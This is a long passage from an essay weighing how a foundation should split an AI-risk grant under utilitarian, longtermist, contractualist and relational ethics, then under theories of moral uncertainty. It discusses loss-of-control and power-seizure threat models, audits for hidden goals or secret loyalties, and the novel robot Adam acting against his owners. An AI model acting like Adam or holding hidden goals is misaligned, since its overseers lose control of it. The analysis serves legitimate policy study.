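| Its money came from a company whose scoring program harmed the people in D | D | It has profited from the harm and owes them repair |
| Its money came from a company that builds the most capable AI systems | A | It has profited from putting everyone at risk |
| It has long worked with people who live under authoritarian governments | C | It has ties to people who are already resisting domination |
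| It has no special tie to anyone affected | None | The adviser has to compare present wrongs with larger dangers |

The expected QALYs are the same in every row, so a utilitarian would give the same ranking each time unless the foundation's history also changed what the grant could achieve.

### The case against giving extinction priority

In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) use solidarity and Ubuntu in a wider argument against giving priority to the risk of extinction from AI. They don't dismiss the risk, but they want people to consider it alongside three other things, which they set out in a table along these lines.

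| What to consider | Examples | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk from AI | An autonomous system that wipes out humanity | Take it seriously, but don't assume longtermism is the best response |
| Other existential risks | Nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change, drug-resistant infections | Study how the risks affect one another, and build international solidarity |
| AI harms that are not existential | Biased algorithms, false output, lost creative work, misinformation, loss of privacy | Protect vulnerable groups and develop strong governance |
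| Very large benefits from AI | New medicines and green technology | Weigh the benefits as well as the risks |

Part of their case concerns who is giving the warnings. Technology leaders have a financial interest in AI, which gives them a conflict of interest when they lead the debate about its ethics. Effective altruists and longtermists claim to speak for all humanity, but they come mostly from a narrow group of educated people in rich Western countries. These are good reasons to check what these groups say and consult other people, but they don't show that the warnings are false.

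Jecker and colleagues also think it plausible that other threats are at least as likely as AI to become existential. If so, they argue, it would be inconsistent to halt AI development while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections.

They offer no estimates to support that assumption, and many people who study existential risk would reject it. Toby Ord, whose book they quote, guessed in 2020 that AI had about a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century, compared with about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. Ord's figures are also personal judgements, so they don't refute the assumption, but the adviser shouldn't take it for granted. Some of the other threats, probably including drug-resistant infections, could also kill a great many people without ending humanity.

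Even if the assumption is right, it doesn't count much against A. If a society neglects nuclear war, it could become consistent by doing more about nuclear war rather than less about AI. The foundation also isn't choosing between A and disarmament, since it is funding only AI risk work.

The argument about benefits matters more for option E, advocacy for slower AI development, than for research on keeping AI under control, which doesn't have to slow anything down. Jecker and colleagues cite two new antibiotics, halicin and abaucin, that researchers found with the help of AI. They think such benefits are at least as likely as an existential catastrophe, and warn that a slowdown could delay the benefits.

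Their most distinctive proposal is to reduce existential risks indirectly, by building international solidarity and strengthening shared institutions. They argue that solidarity creates trust, which would help countries deal with several dangers at once. This is plausible, since governments that trust each other can more easily agree on limits to weapons or AI. But trust usually takes a long time to build, so the foundation can't rely on solidarity alone if dangerous AI systems could arrive within a year or two, as Rodriguez fears.

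### Favouring people nearby

Rich people could easily use a framework that gives weight to existing ties as an excuse to look after one another. A wealthy foundation probably has closer ties to universities and technology companies than to people in a distant country who were harmed by a scoring program.

Metz replies that his theory includes impartial duties as well as partial ones. Nearly everyone has the capacity to relate to others, so nearly everyone has full moral status, and close ties add further duties. He also believes in rights that limit what people may do for those close to them. His critic Edwin Etieyibo asks why a firm shouldn't sell cigarettes only to distant strangers and share the profits with its own community. Metz answers that the firm would be exploiting the strangers' addiction and giving them a deadly disease, which is wrong whoever benefits. By the same reasoning,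 a lender may not test an unreliable scoring program on foreigners to protect its customers at home.

Cases where nobody violates a right are harder. Etieyibo compares giving a stranger abroad a farming tool they need to survive with giving one's own son a toy or new shoes, and thinks the stranger's need should come first. Metz says it depends on details, such as whether the son's old shoes have worn out. He concludes that people may sometimes put the moderate needs of those close to them, but not their trivial wishes, before a stranger's urgent needs.

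Many people will think this allows too much favouritism, and the favouritism could decide the adviser's ranking. Suppose the foundation had close ties to the 20,000 people in D. A wrongly refused loan is a moderate harm and death is an urgent one, so Metz's view might allow the foundation to fund D before A or B. Etieyibo would have the foundation meet the most urgent need, which means funding A or B. Metz doesn't say how much extra weight close ties should carry, and he would probably reject any fixed multiplier.

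### Whether numbers count

Relational ethicists can also seem indifferent to how many people a grant helps. If D helped 20 people instead of 20,000, it would still repair a wrong, but hardly anyone would spend $10 million on it.

Metz gives some weight to numbers. He accepts that if a self-driving car must hit either two pedestrians or one, it seems right to hit the one. He objects to a car killing a pedestrian on its way to the hospital because that would sacrifice one person to rescue others. The adviser's choice is closer to the first case, since none of the four grants sacrifices anybody. So someone who accepts Metz's argument from dignity could still choose A or B because it would save more lives. To put D first, they would need a further reason, such as a debt to the people harmed.

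Metz's theory gives no rule for how much numbers count, and Woodard's criticism suggests this may be a deeper problem. He asks why the capacity for communal relationships should be valuable unless the relationships themselves are. People also use that capacity to form miserable relationships, and it is hard to explain why nobody should encourage these without saying that some relationships are better than others. But if good relationships are what matters, it seems better to have more of them.

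Woodard suggests an alternative that combines relationships with welfare. Friendly relationships contribute a great deal to well-being, so a society could adopt practices that support them and ask everyone to take part. One such practice might require those who profit from a harm to help repair it. A foundation that had profited from the harm in D would then fund D even if another grant would do somewhat more good, because people are better off when everyone follows the practice. This is close to indirect utilitarianism, and Metz rejects it. For example, he thinks people should greet their elders out of respect, not just because everyone benefits from the custom.

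### What the foundation owes to strangers

Nearly everyone the foundation could help is a stranger to it. Molefe argues that Metz's early principle works badly for strangers, because sharing a way of life requires people to recognise each other as members of the same group. A passer-by who saves a drowning child has no such relationship with her, so the early principle absurdly implies that the rescue isn't fully right.

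The later versions avoid that result, since the child has the capacity to relate to others whoever rescues her. But the 8 billion people who would benefit from A, B and C also have this capacity, as do the people in D, so it doesn't help the adviser rank the options. Asking who caused a harm and who profits from it helps more, but only if the foundation or its donors had some part in the harm. If they didn't, the adviser may have to rank the options by urgency or the number of people affected, which the other frameworks handle better.

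Someone choosing a career has to decide how much their own interests count. Molefe imagines having enough money for either his own doctoral studies or a friend's first degree. He thinks Metz's theory would always favour the friend, leaving no room for a person's own projects. Metz has since suggested that people also have duties to themselves, which they can weigh against what they owe others. A researcher could then turn down a job on A or D because it would make her miserable, without having to argue that someone else would do it better.

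### Community across generations

Ranking by relationships seems to work even less well for future people than for strangers. Nobody alive now can cooperate with someone who will be born in 300 years, or ask what they need. Jecker and colleagues agree with person-affecting views that people who never exist are not wronged. They also describe Ubuntu as a "family first" ethic that permits some partiality towards people alive now.

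But they also cite the philosopher Kevin Behrens, who argues that African thinkers tend to see past, present and future generations as one community, joined by something like a family bond. That makes it much less clear whom "family first" favours. If later generations belong to the family, the principle is no reason to dismiss them, though parents may still owe more to their living children than to remote descendants.

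Behrens's idea may also help with the non-identity problem, because a community can owe something to its future members whoever they turn out to be, much as a village can maintain a well for people not yet born. Extinction would then be a loss to the community itself, since no one would be left to inherit what earlier generations built and passed on.

Not every relational ethicist will accept this. In some African traditions, ancestors survive the death of their bodies and still guide their clan, so the community literally includes the dead. Metz leaves ancestors out of the foundations of his theory because he wants it to appeal to people who don't believe in them. Those people need another reason to count distant generations as part of their community, such as gratitude for what they inherited.

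This kind of duty also differs from the longtermist's because it comes from belonging to a continuing community, so it doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people who might live. An adviser who accepts it has a reason to fund A or C so that the next generation can exist and live freely, without having to estimate how many generations will follow.

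## Where the frameworks recommend different work

The adviser now has several rankings of options A (research against loss of control), B (safeguards against AI-assisted biological attacks), C (work against the use of AI to seize power) and D (audits and legal aid). The table gives the assumption behind each ranking.

| Framework | Assumption | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Only people alive now count | B, A, C, D |
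| | Only people alive now count, and the chance of AI killing everyone is 1 in 10,000 instead of 5% | B, C, D, A |
| | One future generation also counts | C, A, B, D |
| | The estimates for A, B and C are ten times too high | D, B, A, C |
| Effective altruism | Only people alive now count, and other funders treble their spending on B | A, C, B, D |
| Longtermism | 100 trillion people are still to come | C, A, B, D |
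| | The adviser follows Maxipok, and the tyranny in C is not an existential catastrophe | A first |
| | The adviser ignores any chance below 1 in a million | B, D (A and C drop out) |
| Contractualism | Each person's expected gain matters, not the sum | D, B, A, C |
| Relational ethics | The foundation's money came from a company that harmed the people in D | D first |
| | Its money came from a company that builds the most capable AI | A first |
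| | It has long worked with people under authoritarian governments | C first |
| | It has no special tie to anyone affected | No fixed order |

Every option ranks first in at least one row, and a utilitarian could rank B, C or D first. Whether someone counts future people often predicts their recommendation better than which framework they follow.

The table leaves out option E, advocacy for slower AI development, and option F, work on the welfare of AI systems. The frameworks differ on what losses a delay would cause, who would bear them, and whether F would benefit anyone.

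### Proposals to slow development

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. If they are right, no medical benefit could justify building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that countries would put into effect in stages. It lists the treaty's drawbacks: people would go without useful AI abilities, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and some governments might gain new ways to become authoritarian. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it.

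Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. He wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that he had changed his mind because AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He called his goal "pacing the frontier" and linked the phrase to an open letter of that name. His plan has three steps: give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, coordinate among companies in democratic countries, and then coordinate with authoritarian governments.

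The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to shut China out of AI governance.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" on 30 November and proposed five principles for legislation. One would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Mynavi News (2026) reports in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* that the company has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others.

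Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If that fails, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it can without losing to China. His group also estimated how much time Anthropic's measures would gain.

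| Measure | Median delay before AI fully automates AI research | Median delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Postponing one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. These estimates are very uncertain, but if they are roughly right, delaying dangerous abilities by a year would require much stronger measures than Amodei's initial waiting period.

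### What a year's delay would cost and save

About 62 million people die every year. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Suppose a year's delay in AI development holds medicine back by a year, and the lost treatments would have given half of those 62 million people ten more years in full health. The world would then lose 310 million QALYs, compared with 320 billion if everyone alive died. A utilitarian who counts only people alive now should therefore accept the delay if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

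Whether a year's delay would do more good than harm depends on how high the risk is. According to the treaty proposal, many people put the chance that future AI advances will cause extinction at around 10%. In that case, the delay would have to remove only about 1% of the risk to be worthwhile. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, the delay would do more harm than good even if it removed all of the risk.

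The required reduction in risk also depends on the assumption about medicine. With the 1,400-year life expectancy in Bostrom's timing model, the delay would have to lower the risk by about 0.8 percentage points, or by about 2.5 percentage points at the higher death rate he uses.

The benefit also depends on what researchers do with the time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses at different points during a period of very rapid AI progress. A month's pause at the start lowers cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk, by 0.117. If companies also move computing power from other research into safety research, the reduction is 0.255. Later pauses achieve less, and after about month 16 they do more harm than good, because the AI system already in use is dangerous by then and little risk remains after the pause for new knowledge to reduce.

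This result favours an early pause, whereas Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* accepts that a later pause could be worth more if stronger models make safety research more productive. Amodei changed his mind about timing for a similar reason. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from such weak models, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

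### How the frameworks judge the delay

An effective altruist would point out that the foundation can only raise the chance of a year's delay. If a year's delay lowered the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point, it would save 3.2 billion QALYs and lose 310 million, for a net gain of about 2.9 billion. To match B's 40,000 QALYs, a $10 million campaign would have to raise the chance of that delay by about 1 in 72,000.

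How much time a campaign gained would depend heavily on its aim. On Lifland's figures, a law requiring a 60- to 90-day waiting period would gain more than 20 times as much time as persuading one more company to postpone a training run for six weeks.

Another petition might add little, since a moratorium already has a lot of support. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The paper also argues that a moratorium can be in a country's own interest if the harm it would suffer from losing control is greater than its expected gain from winning the race. The foundation might therefore do more good by studying that harm, or by finding ways for rival countries to check that the others are keeping an agreement.

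For a longtermist, the medical benefits lost by delaying AI for a year matter very little, because one year is a millionth of a million-year future. But a delay could also affect the far future by leaving humanity exposed to other dangers for longer. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, records the argument that advanced AI would protect humanity from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and climate change. Ord's estimates imply an existential risk of about 7% per century from everything except AI, or roughly 0.07 percentage points a year. If advanced AI would end all those dangers, a year's delay would have to lower the risk from AI by at least that much to avoid raising the total risk.

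A treaty could also help someone seize power. Suppose the delay lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and humanity otherwise has a 90% chance of surviving. If enforcing the treaty raised the chance of the tyranny in option C by more than about 2.2 percentage points, the future would be worse in expectation. According to the treaty proposal, its plan carries less authoritarian risk than the current course, but a longtermist should want evidence for this before funding E.

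The harms and benefits of waiting also fall on different people. Those who are old or seriously ill would lose most, while the young would gain most from a lower risk of extinction. AI companies would lose revenue, although they could keep their competitive positions if they all slowed down together. People in countries without large AI companies would wait longer for new medicines and have little say in the decision.

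Relational ethicists would object to adding these up as if they all happened to one person. A patient who might die during the delay has a strong claim to be heard, and so does everyone the companies put at risk for profit without asking. The American polling gives some evidence of what people would consent to, but Americans are only about 4% of the world's population. A relational adviser might fund E on condition that the campaign consults patients and seeks an exemption for specialised medical AI.

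The adviser would also consider how the proposal treats other countries. Amodei wants China to cooperate eventually, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also supports restricting its access to advanced chips. The restrictions may prevent China from overtaking the United States during a slowdown, but they make trust harder to build. Lifland's plan gives China a larger part in setting the terms, at least at first. If talks failed, he would also try to slow China down.

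### When an AI system might be able to suffer

Option F is worth funding for its own sake only if some AI systems are moral patients. For utilitarians, that depends on sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain. Since nobody can yet tell whether an AI system is sentient, utilitarians multiply the probability of sentience by the number of systems and the benefit to each.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a certain kind of AI system is sentient, and 100 million copies are running. If the grant improves a year of each copy's existence by 1% of the value of a healthy human year, the expected benefit is 1,000 QALYs, so F ranks below D. With 10 billion copies, the expected benefit is 100,000 QALYs, and F ranks above B.

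The adviser can't be confident in any of these numbers. It isn't even clear whether to count each copy of a model or each conversation as one being. The grant could also do harm if people misunderstand what is good for such a system.

Consciousness research doesn't settle the matter. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) describes a 2023 assessment in which Butlin and colleagues checked AI systems for features that leading theories associate with consciousness. They found that no system at the time met the criteria but that some future systems could. AI has changed a great deal since then. Also in 2023, the philosopher David Chalmers concluded that nobody could tell from a language model's behaviour alone whether it was conscious.

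Effective altruists would also ask whether the work can wait. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the argument that people should work only on making superintelligence safe and leave most other problems for it to solve. A safe superintelligence might well know more about consciousness than anyone alive today, but its help would come too late for any systems that suffered before it was built. Early laws on digital minds could also become permanent, which gives longtermists another reason not to wait.

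### When social ties decide who counts

Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022), in *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, use two robots from novels to show how an Ubuntu view differs. In Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, Klara is the companion of a seriously ill girl and becomes close to her family. In Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, Adam is sentient and highly intelligent, but he gives his owners' money to charity and reports one of them for lying in court. She goes to prison, and the other owner destroys him with a hammer.

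The table summarises which robot would be a "person", a being with high moral status, on three views.

| View | What makes a being a person | Klara | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | Ability to share in community with people, and virtues such as kindness and loyalty | Yes | No |
| Kantian | Sentience, rationality and moral reasoning | Unclear | Yes |
| Utilitarian | Sentience | Unclear | Yes |

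Relational views can grant standing to a machine that may feel nothing and deny full standing to one that suffers. Jecker, Atuire and Ajei think Adam has some standing because of his place in the household, and they consider the attack on him wrong. But they think humans should have the final say on whether to deactivate a dangerous robot.

They would also save a human before a robot, all else being equal, even if the robot could relate to people better than any human can. They point out that American soldiers in Iraq gave medals and funerals to bomb-disposal robots but still sent the robots into danger instead of people. A utilitarian has no reason to prefer humans as such, and would choose the robot if it had more welfare at stake.

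This view works badly for AI systems that have no social ties. Millions of agents might write software in a data centre without forming a relationship with anyone. If they could suffer, a utilitarian might regard them as the strongest case for F, while someone who relied on social ties might overlook them. A company could also make its products seem to deserve protection by designing them to be lovable. Jecker, Atuire and Ajei reply in part that people should design robots to serve communities, not to make a profit.

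Metz's version of relational ethics could include more systems, because it requires only the capacity for communal relationships. On his account, a person must be able to care about others and identify with them, and human beings must be able to care about and identify with that person. In *Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood*, Wareham (2023) thinks an AI system could meet both conditions. People already treat some robots as companions and sympathise with artificial characters in films.

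One objection is that a machine may only imitate care. Wareham replies that to pass as human without understanding, a device would need to store more pieces of information than there are particles in the universe. This may be true of a machine that looks up a stored reply to every possible remark, but language models don't work that way. They can hold convincing conversations on ordinary computer hardware, and people still disagree about whether they understand anything.

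Wareham also argues that it is worse to deny moral status to a being that has it than to grant it to one that doesn't. He contrasts the treatment of slaves with the ancient Egyptians' reverence for cats. This is a good reason to take precautions that require little sacrifice, but wrongly granting moral status could be far more serious with AI than with cats. If people gave a dangerous system with no experiences a right not to be shut down, they would weaken option A without benefiting the system.

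Developers have taken a few modest precautions. Anthropic started a research programme on the welfare of its models in April 2025, and that August it allowed two of them to end persistently abusive conversations. A measure like this requires so few resources that it could be worthwhile even if the chance of sentience is very low. However, none of Amodei's five principles for legislation concerns the welfare of AI systems, and Pasandi and Pasandi found that all seven governance frameworks they compared treat AI purely as a tool.

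### How each framework would direct the same audit

Advisers who agree on funding an audit may still want the auditor to investigate different things. Suppose the foundation funds an audit of an AI company whose model screens loan applications, answers questions about biology, runs a companion app and helps write the code for its successor.

| Framework | What the auditor should look for | Where to look |
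|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Failures with the largest expected harm, such as useful help for someone making a virus | The uses that could harm the most people |
| Effective altruism | Serious dangers that no other evaluator is checking | Parts of the company that outsiders haven't examined, or another company altogether |
| Longtermism | Hidden goals, secret loyalty to one person or government, and changes that no human understands | Training and internal use, before release |
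| Relational ethics | Whether people can challenge the company's decisions and get redress | Among loan applicants, users of the app and people the data leaves out |

Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators suits a longtermist best. The evaluators would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished product, and check whether staff follow the safety practices the company claims to follow. A longtermist who cares most about option C would also have them search for instructions that make the model obey one executive or government over everyone else.

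An effective altruist might decide not to fund another evaluation team at OpenAI or Anthropic, because outside evaluators already work with both companies and a new team could repeat their work. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that xAI or Meta could easily produce risk reports that met a legal requirement without revealing much. If so, an audit of xAI or Meta could find more.

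A relational ethicist would want the auditor to talk to the loan applicants. An error rate can show how often the model wrongly rejects applicants, but not whether they know a program was involved or what they want the lender to do about it. Pasandi and Pasandi propose "relational impact assessments" for AI systems with which people form lasting bonds. They cite a study of Replika, a companion app, which found that users' mental health got worse after the company changed its companions' personalities. An auditor who only tested the model for dangerous abilities would miss that harm.

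If the foundation also cared about option F, a utilitarian would ask the auditor to look for the features that theories of consciousness identify. A follower of Jecker, Atuire and Ajei would be more interested in how the companion behaves towards its users and what part it plays in their lives.

### Where the frameworks agree

All four frameworks give the adviser reasons to support independent audits, public reporting of serious incidents and penalties for companies that hide them. They also give reasons to start early. Bristow and colleagues observe that researchers on both sides of the AI debate seem to assume that design flaws will be harder to reverse later. People concerned with discrimination might worry about a biased scoring system that every lender adopts, and people concerned with loss of control about a training method that produces hidden goals.

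This agreement could depend on the facts. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if the leading arguments for existential risk from AI are weak, present harms from AI and causes such as poverty and global health become relatively more important. An adviser can test a joint audit by changing only the assumed level of risk.

Suppose the auditor can use the same access to look for both kinds of harm, and achieves 80% of what funding A would achieve and 80% of what funding D would. For the separate audits column, suppose instead that each audit gets half the money and achieves half as much.

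| Chance that AI kills everyone | A alone | D alone | Separate audits | Audit with shared access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32,000 | 5,000 | 18,500 | 29,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 64 | 5,000 | 2,532 | 4,051 |

The audit with shared access comes fairly close to the better of A and D in both rows, so the case for it holds even if the risk is 500 times lower. Separate audits do much worse. Before relying on the agreement, the adviser should find out whether one team can do both jobs.

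The frameworks agree on a year's delay under a much narrower range of assumptions. If the risk is 5% and researchers use the time well, every framework can support the delay. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, a utilitarian who counts only people alive now should oppose the delay, and so should a longtermist who expects advanced AI to end other dangers. A relational ethicist might still object to companies building superintelligence without public consent.

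The case for audits also depends on whether auditors get the access they need. thezvi reports that companies are not giving evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect their intellectual property. An audit with limited access could reassure the public without finding the problem. A longtermist might then prefer direct limits on AI research, and a relational ethicist might prefer to pay for lawsuits that force the company to hand over documents.

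Timing could also lead them to recommend different work. If companies could build uncontrollable systems within 12 to 18 months, as Rodriguez fears, a law that took three years to pass would come too late for A, but it could still, for decades, help people who are wrongly refused loans. A longtermist would want the foundation to pay for evaluators who can start now under voluntary agreements, while an adviser who cared most about D could reasonably recommend spending the same money on getting the law passed.

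## Dividing a budget when the frameworks disagree

An adviser who is sure of one framework can follow its ranking, but many people aren't sure of any. They may find utilitarianism plausible, suspect that longtermists are right about future people, and still feel that a foundation owes most to people who have already been wronged. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and learning more about AI would not remove it.

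Suppose the adviser's credence, or degree of belief, is 40% in the view that only the welfare of people alive now counts, 30% in a longtermism that includes trajectory change as well as survival, and 30% in a relational view. The table shows what each view implies about the four options, in its own terms.

| Option | People alive now (40%) | Longtermism (30%) | Relational view (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
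| A. Research against loss of control | 32,000 QALYs | 10 million lives | No special claim |
| B. Safeguards against AI-assisted biological attack | 40,000 QALYs | Nothing | No special claim |
| C. Work against the use of AI to seize power | 16,000 QALYs | 22.5 million lives | A fairly strong claim |
| D. Audits and legal aid | 5,000 QALYs | Nothing | The strongest claim |

The longtermist column assumes 100 trillion future people and a 10% chance that an existential catastrophe happens anyway, so C is worth slightly less than its earlier value of 25 million lives. The relational column is an invented judgement.

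### Following the most likely view

The simplest method, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to act on whichever view seems most likely to be true. The adviser would then give all $10 million to B. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) argues that the method leads to consistent choices over time and never requires comparing value across theories.

But the result depends on how the adviser counts theories. Suppose she notices that her first view comes in two versions, one of which gives less weight to later years of life, and she gives each version 20%. Longtermism and the relational view then tie for first place at 30% each. Under this method she should stop funding B, even though both versions of her first view still favour it and her overall beliefs haven't changed.

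Gustafsson and Torpman solve this by treating two versions of a theory as one only if the person is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that this splits people's credence among many slightly different theories. They imagine someone with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 slightly different versions of prioritarianism. She would have to follow utilitarianism even when she was 98% sure that doing so was wrong.

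A natural fix is to choose the option most likely to be right, whichever theories support it. In the adviser's case that is still B, at 40%. But if the foundation had long worked with people under authoritarian governments, the relational view could favour C, which would then be the most likely to be right, at 60%.

This repair doesn't account for how much is at stake. In one of MacAskill and colleagues' examples, Susan has three ways to use a medicine and is evenly split on whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters. The first option is right if the chimpanzee's welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, and the second is the reverse. The third is slightly wrong either way. Most people would choose the third, although Susan is certain that it isn't the best option.

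Gustafsson has also become less confident in the method he defended. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, he argues that the method can lead someone to make a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory she finds at all plausible. He finds the same problem in other methods that avoid comparing value across theories.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

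MacAskill and colleagues prefer to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. For each option, the adviser multiplies its "choiceworthiness" (the strength of the reasons to choose it) under each view by her credence in that view. She adds up the results to get the option's expected choiceworthiness, then picks the option with the highest total.

One of their arguments is that people often can't tell which kind of uncertainty they have. Sophie is sure it would be wrong to eat a chicken if chickens were persons, but she doesn't know whether they are. Her doubt may be about what chickens can experience, which is a factual question, or about what makes a being a person, which is a moral one. It would be strange if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken. An adviser considering option F, work on the welfare of AI systems, is in much the same position.

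This method handles Susan's case well, because a small loss under both views can be better than a risk of a very large one. But the adviser needs a common unit, and the obvious choice, a year of life, gives longtermism nearly all the influence. If a year of life counts the same on her first two views, and each future person lives for 80 years, C is worth 1.8 billion life-years on the longtermist view. At 30% credence, that adds 540 million life-years to C's total, while the first view adds 16,000 to B's.

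Her credences would hardly matter. If she otherwise counted only people alive now, a credence in longtermism of about 1 in 75,000 would be enough to put C ahead of B. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives a less attractive example. Someone might have a very small credence in the view that killing any animal, even the smallest insect, is as bad as killing a human. Under this method, that view could dominate most of her decisions. This is the moral version of the problem of tiny probabilities of vast benefits.

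A longtermist could reply that if the stakes are that high, they should dominate. That would be a good reply if the adviser knew that the two views measured the stakes in the same unit.

### Whether value can be compared across theories

Total and average utilitarianism show how much can depend on the choice of unit. On the total view, giving one person an extra year of happy life is equally good however many other people exist. On the average view, the same year matters less in a larger population because it raises average welfare by less.

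MacAskill and colleagues consider two ways to put the total and average views on a common scale. If the adviser assumes that a benefit matters equally on both views in a world with only one person, the total view will determine nearly all her decisions about population today. With 8 billion people alive, the same benefit counts 8 billion times as much on the total view as on the average view. If she instead assumes that the benefit matters equally on both views in a world of 10^100 people, the average view will determine nearly all her decisions. Neither view provides a basis for choosing between these assumptions.

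Some comparisons seem easier. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that failing to give to people in extreme poverty is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. MacAskill and colleagues ask whether someone who doubts this should give $3,200, then roughly the cost of saving a child's life. They think refusing to spend that much to rescue a child would be clearly wrong, even if the child had only a 1 in 10 chance of drowning without help. If so, not giving when Singer is right would be at least ten times as bad as giving when he is wrong, so a 10% credence in his view is enough reason to give. They are much less sure that refusing would be wrong if the chance of drowning were 1 in 100.

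The adviser could try something similar with her relational view by asking herself how many extra lives B would have to save before she would leave the people in D without redress. If she would do so for 500 lives but not for 50, she has at least a rough exchange rate. Gustafsson and Torpman would object that her answer describes her own attitudes and not a relation between the theories, but it may still be the best information she has.

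### Putting the views on a common scale

If no such comparison is possible, the adviser can give each view the same range. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best option as equally good on every view and the worst as equally bad, so the best scores 1 and the worst 0. For people alive now, A is 27,000 QALYs better than the worst option and B, the best option, is 35,000 better, so A scores 27,000 ÷ 35,000, or 0.771. On the relational view, the adviser simply decides that C is halfway between the worst option and the best.

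| Option | People alive now (40%) | Longtermism (30%) | Relational view (30%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.771 | 0.444 | 0 | 0.44 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.314 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

C wins, although it comes third for people alive now and second on the relational view. The result depends heavily on the invented relational scores. If the adviser decided that companies wrong everyone when they risk human extinction for profit, and so gave A a relational score of 0.5 as well, A's total would rise to 0.59, narrowly beating C's.

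An option that nobody would fund can also change the winner. Imagine a fifth applicant whose project would do no more for people alive now than D, has no relational claim, and would damage the far future three times as much as C would improve it. This project sets a new zero on the longtermist scale, so B and D, which do nothing for the far future, now score 0.75 on that view. B's total rises to 0.63 while C's stays at 0.58, so the adviser would move $10 million to B.

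Scaling also hides how much is at stake. If the best and worst options differed by a single QALY for people alive now, they would still score 1 and 0.

Lockhart defended his rule as fair to the theories, like giving each voter an equal vote. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli replied that it is arbitrary, because many other rules also treat theories equally in some respect. MacAskill and colleagues argue that it isn't the best way to treat theories equally. In their example, Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible act is as good as saving 10 billion lives and the worst is as bad as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. She has 1% credence in a view that absolutely forbids lying. If she gives both views the same range of value, a lie counts as badly on the second view as that agony does on the first, so even at 1% credence she can't lie to a murderer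 at the door to save her family.

They prefer to equalise variance, which measures how widely a view's scores spread around their average. A view that puts every act at the top or bottom of its range has a large variance for that range, so this method shrinks its scores. In the adviser's case, equalising variance keeps the order C, A, B, D, and A still wins if its relational score rises to 0.5.

However, equalising variance among the five applicants also puts B first. Setting the scale using all the decisions a person could face is part of the solution, because one bad application would then hardly matter. But the adviser would need a way to weight every possible option, which is far more than a foundation can work out for a single grant.

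### Bargaining in a moral parliament

In another approach, which Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 and developed with Toby Ord, the adviser imagines a parliament where each moral view has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote to decide what she should do. Bostrom (2009) described the approach as a metaphor that was "a bit under-determined".

Newberry and Ord suggest a voting rule in which the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. This belief gives even a small group something to offer and a majority a reason to compromise. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Real delegates would soon notice this, but these delegates are imaginary, so we can assume they keep believing that the winner is chosen by chance.

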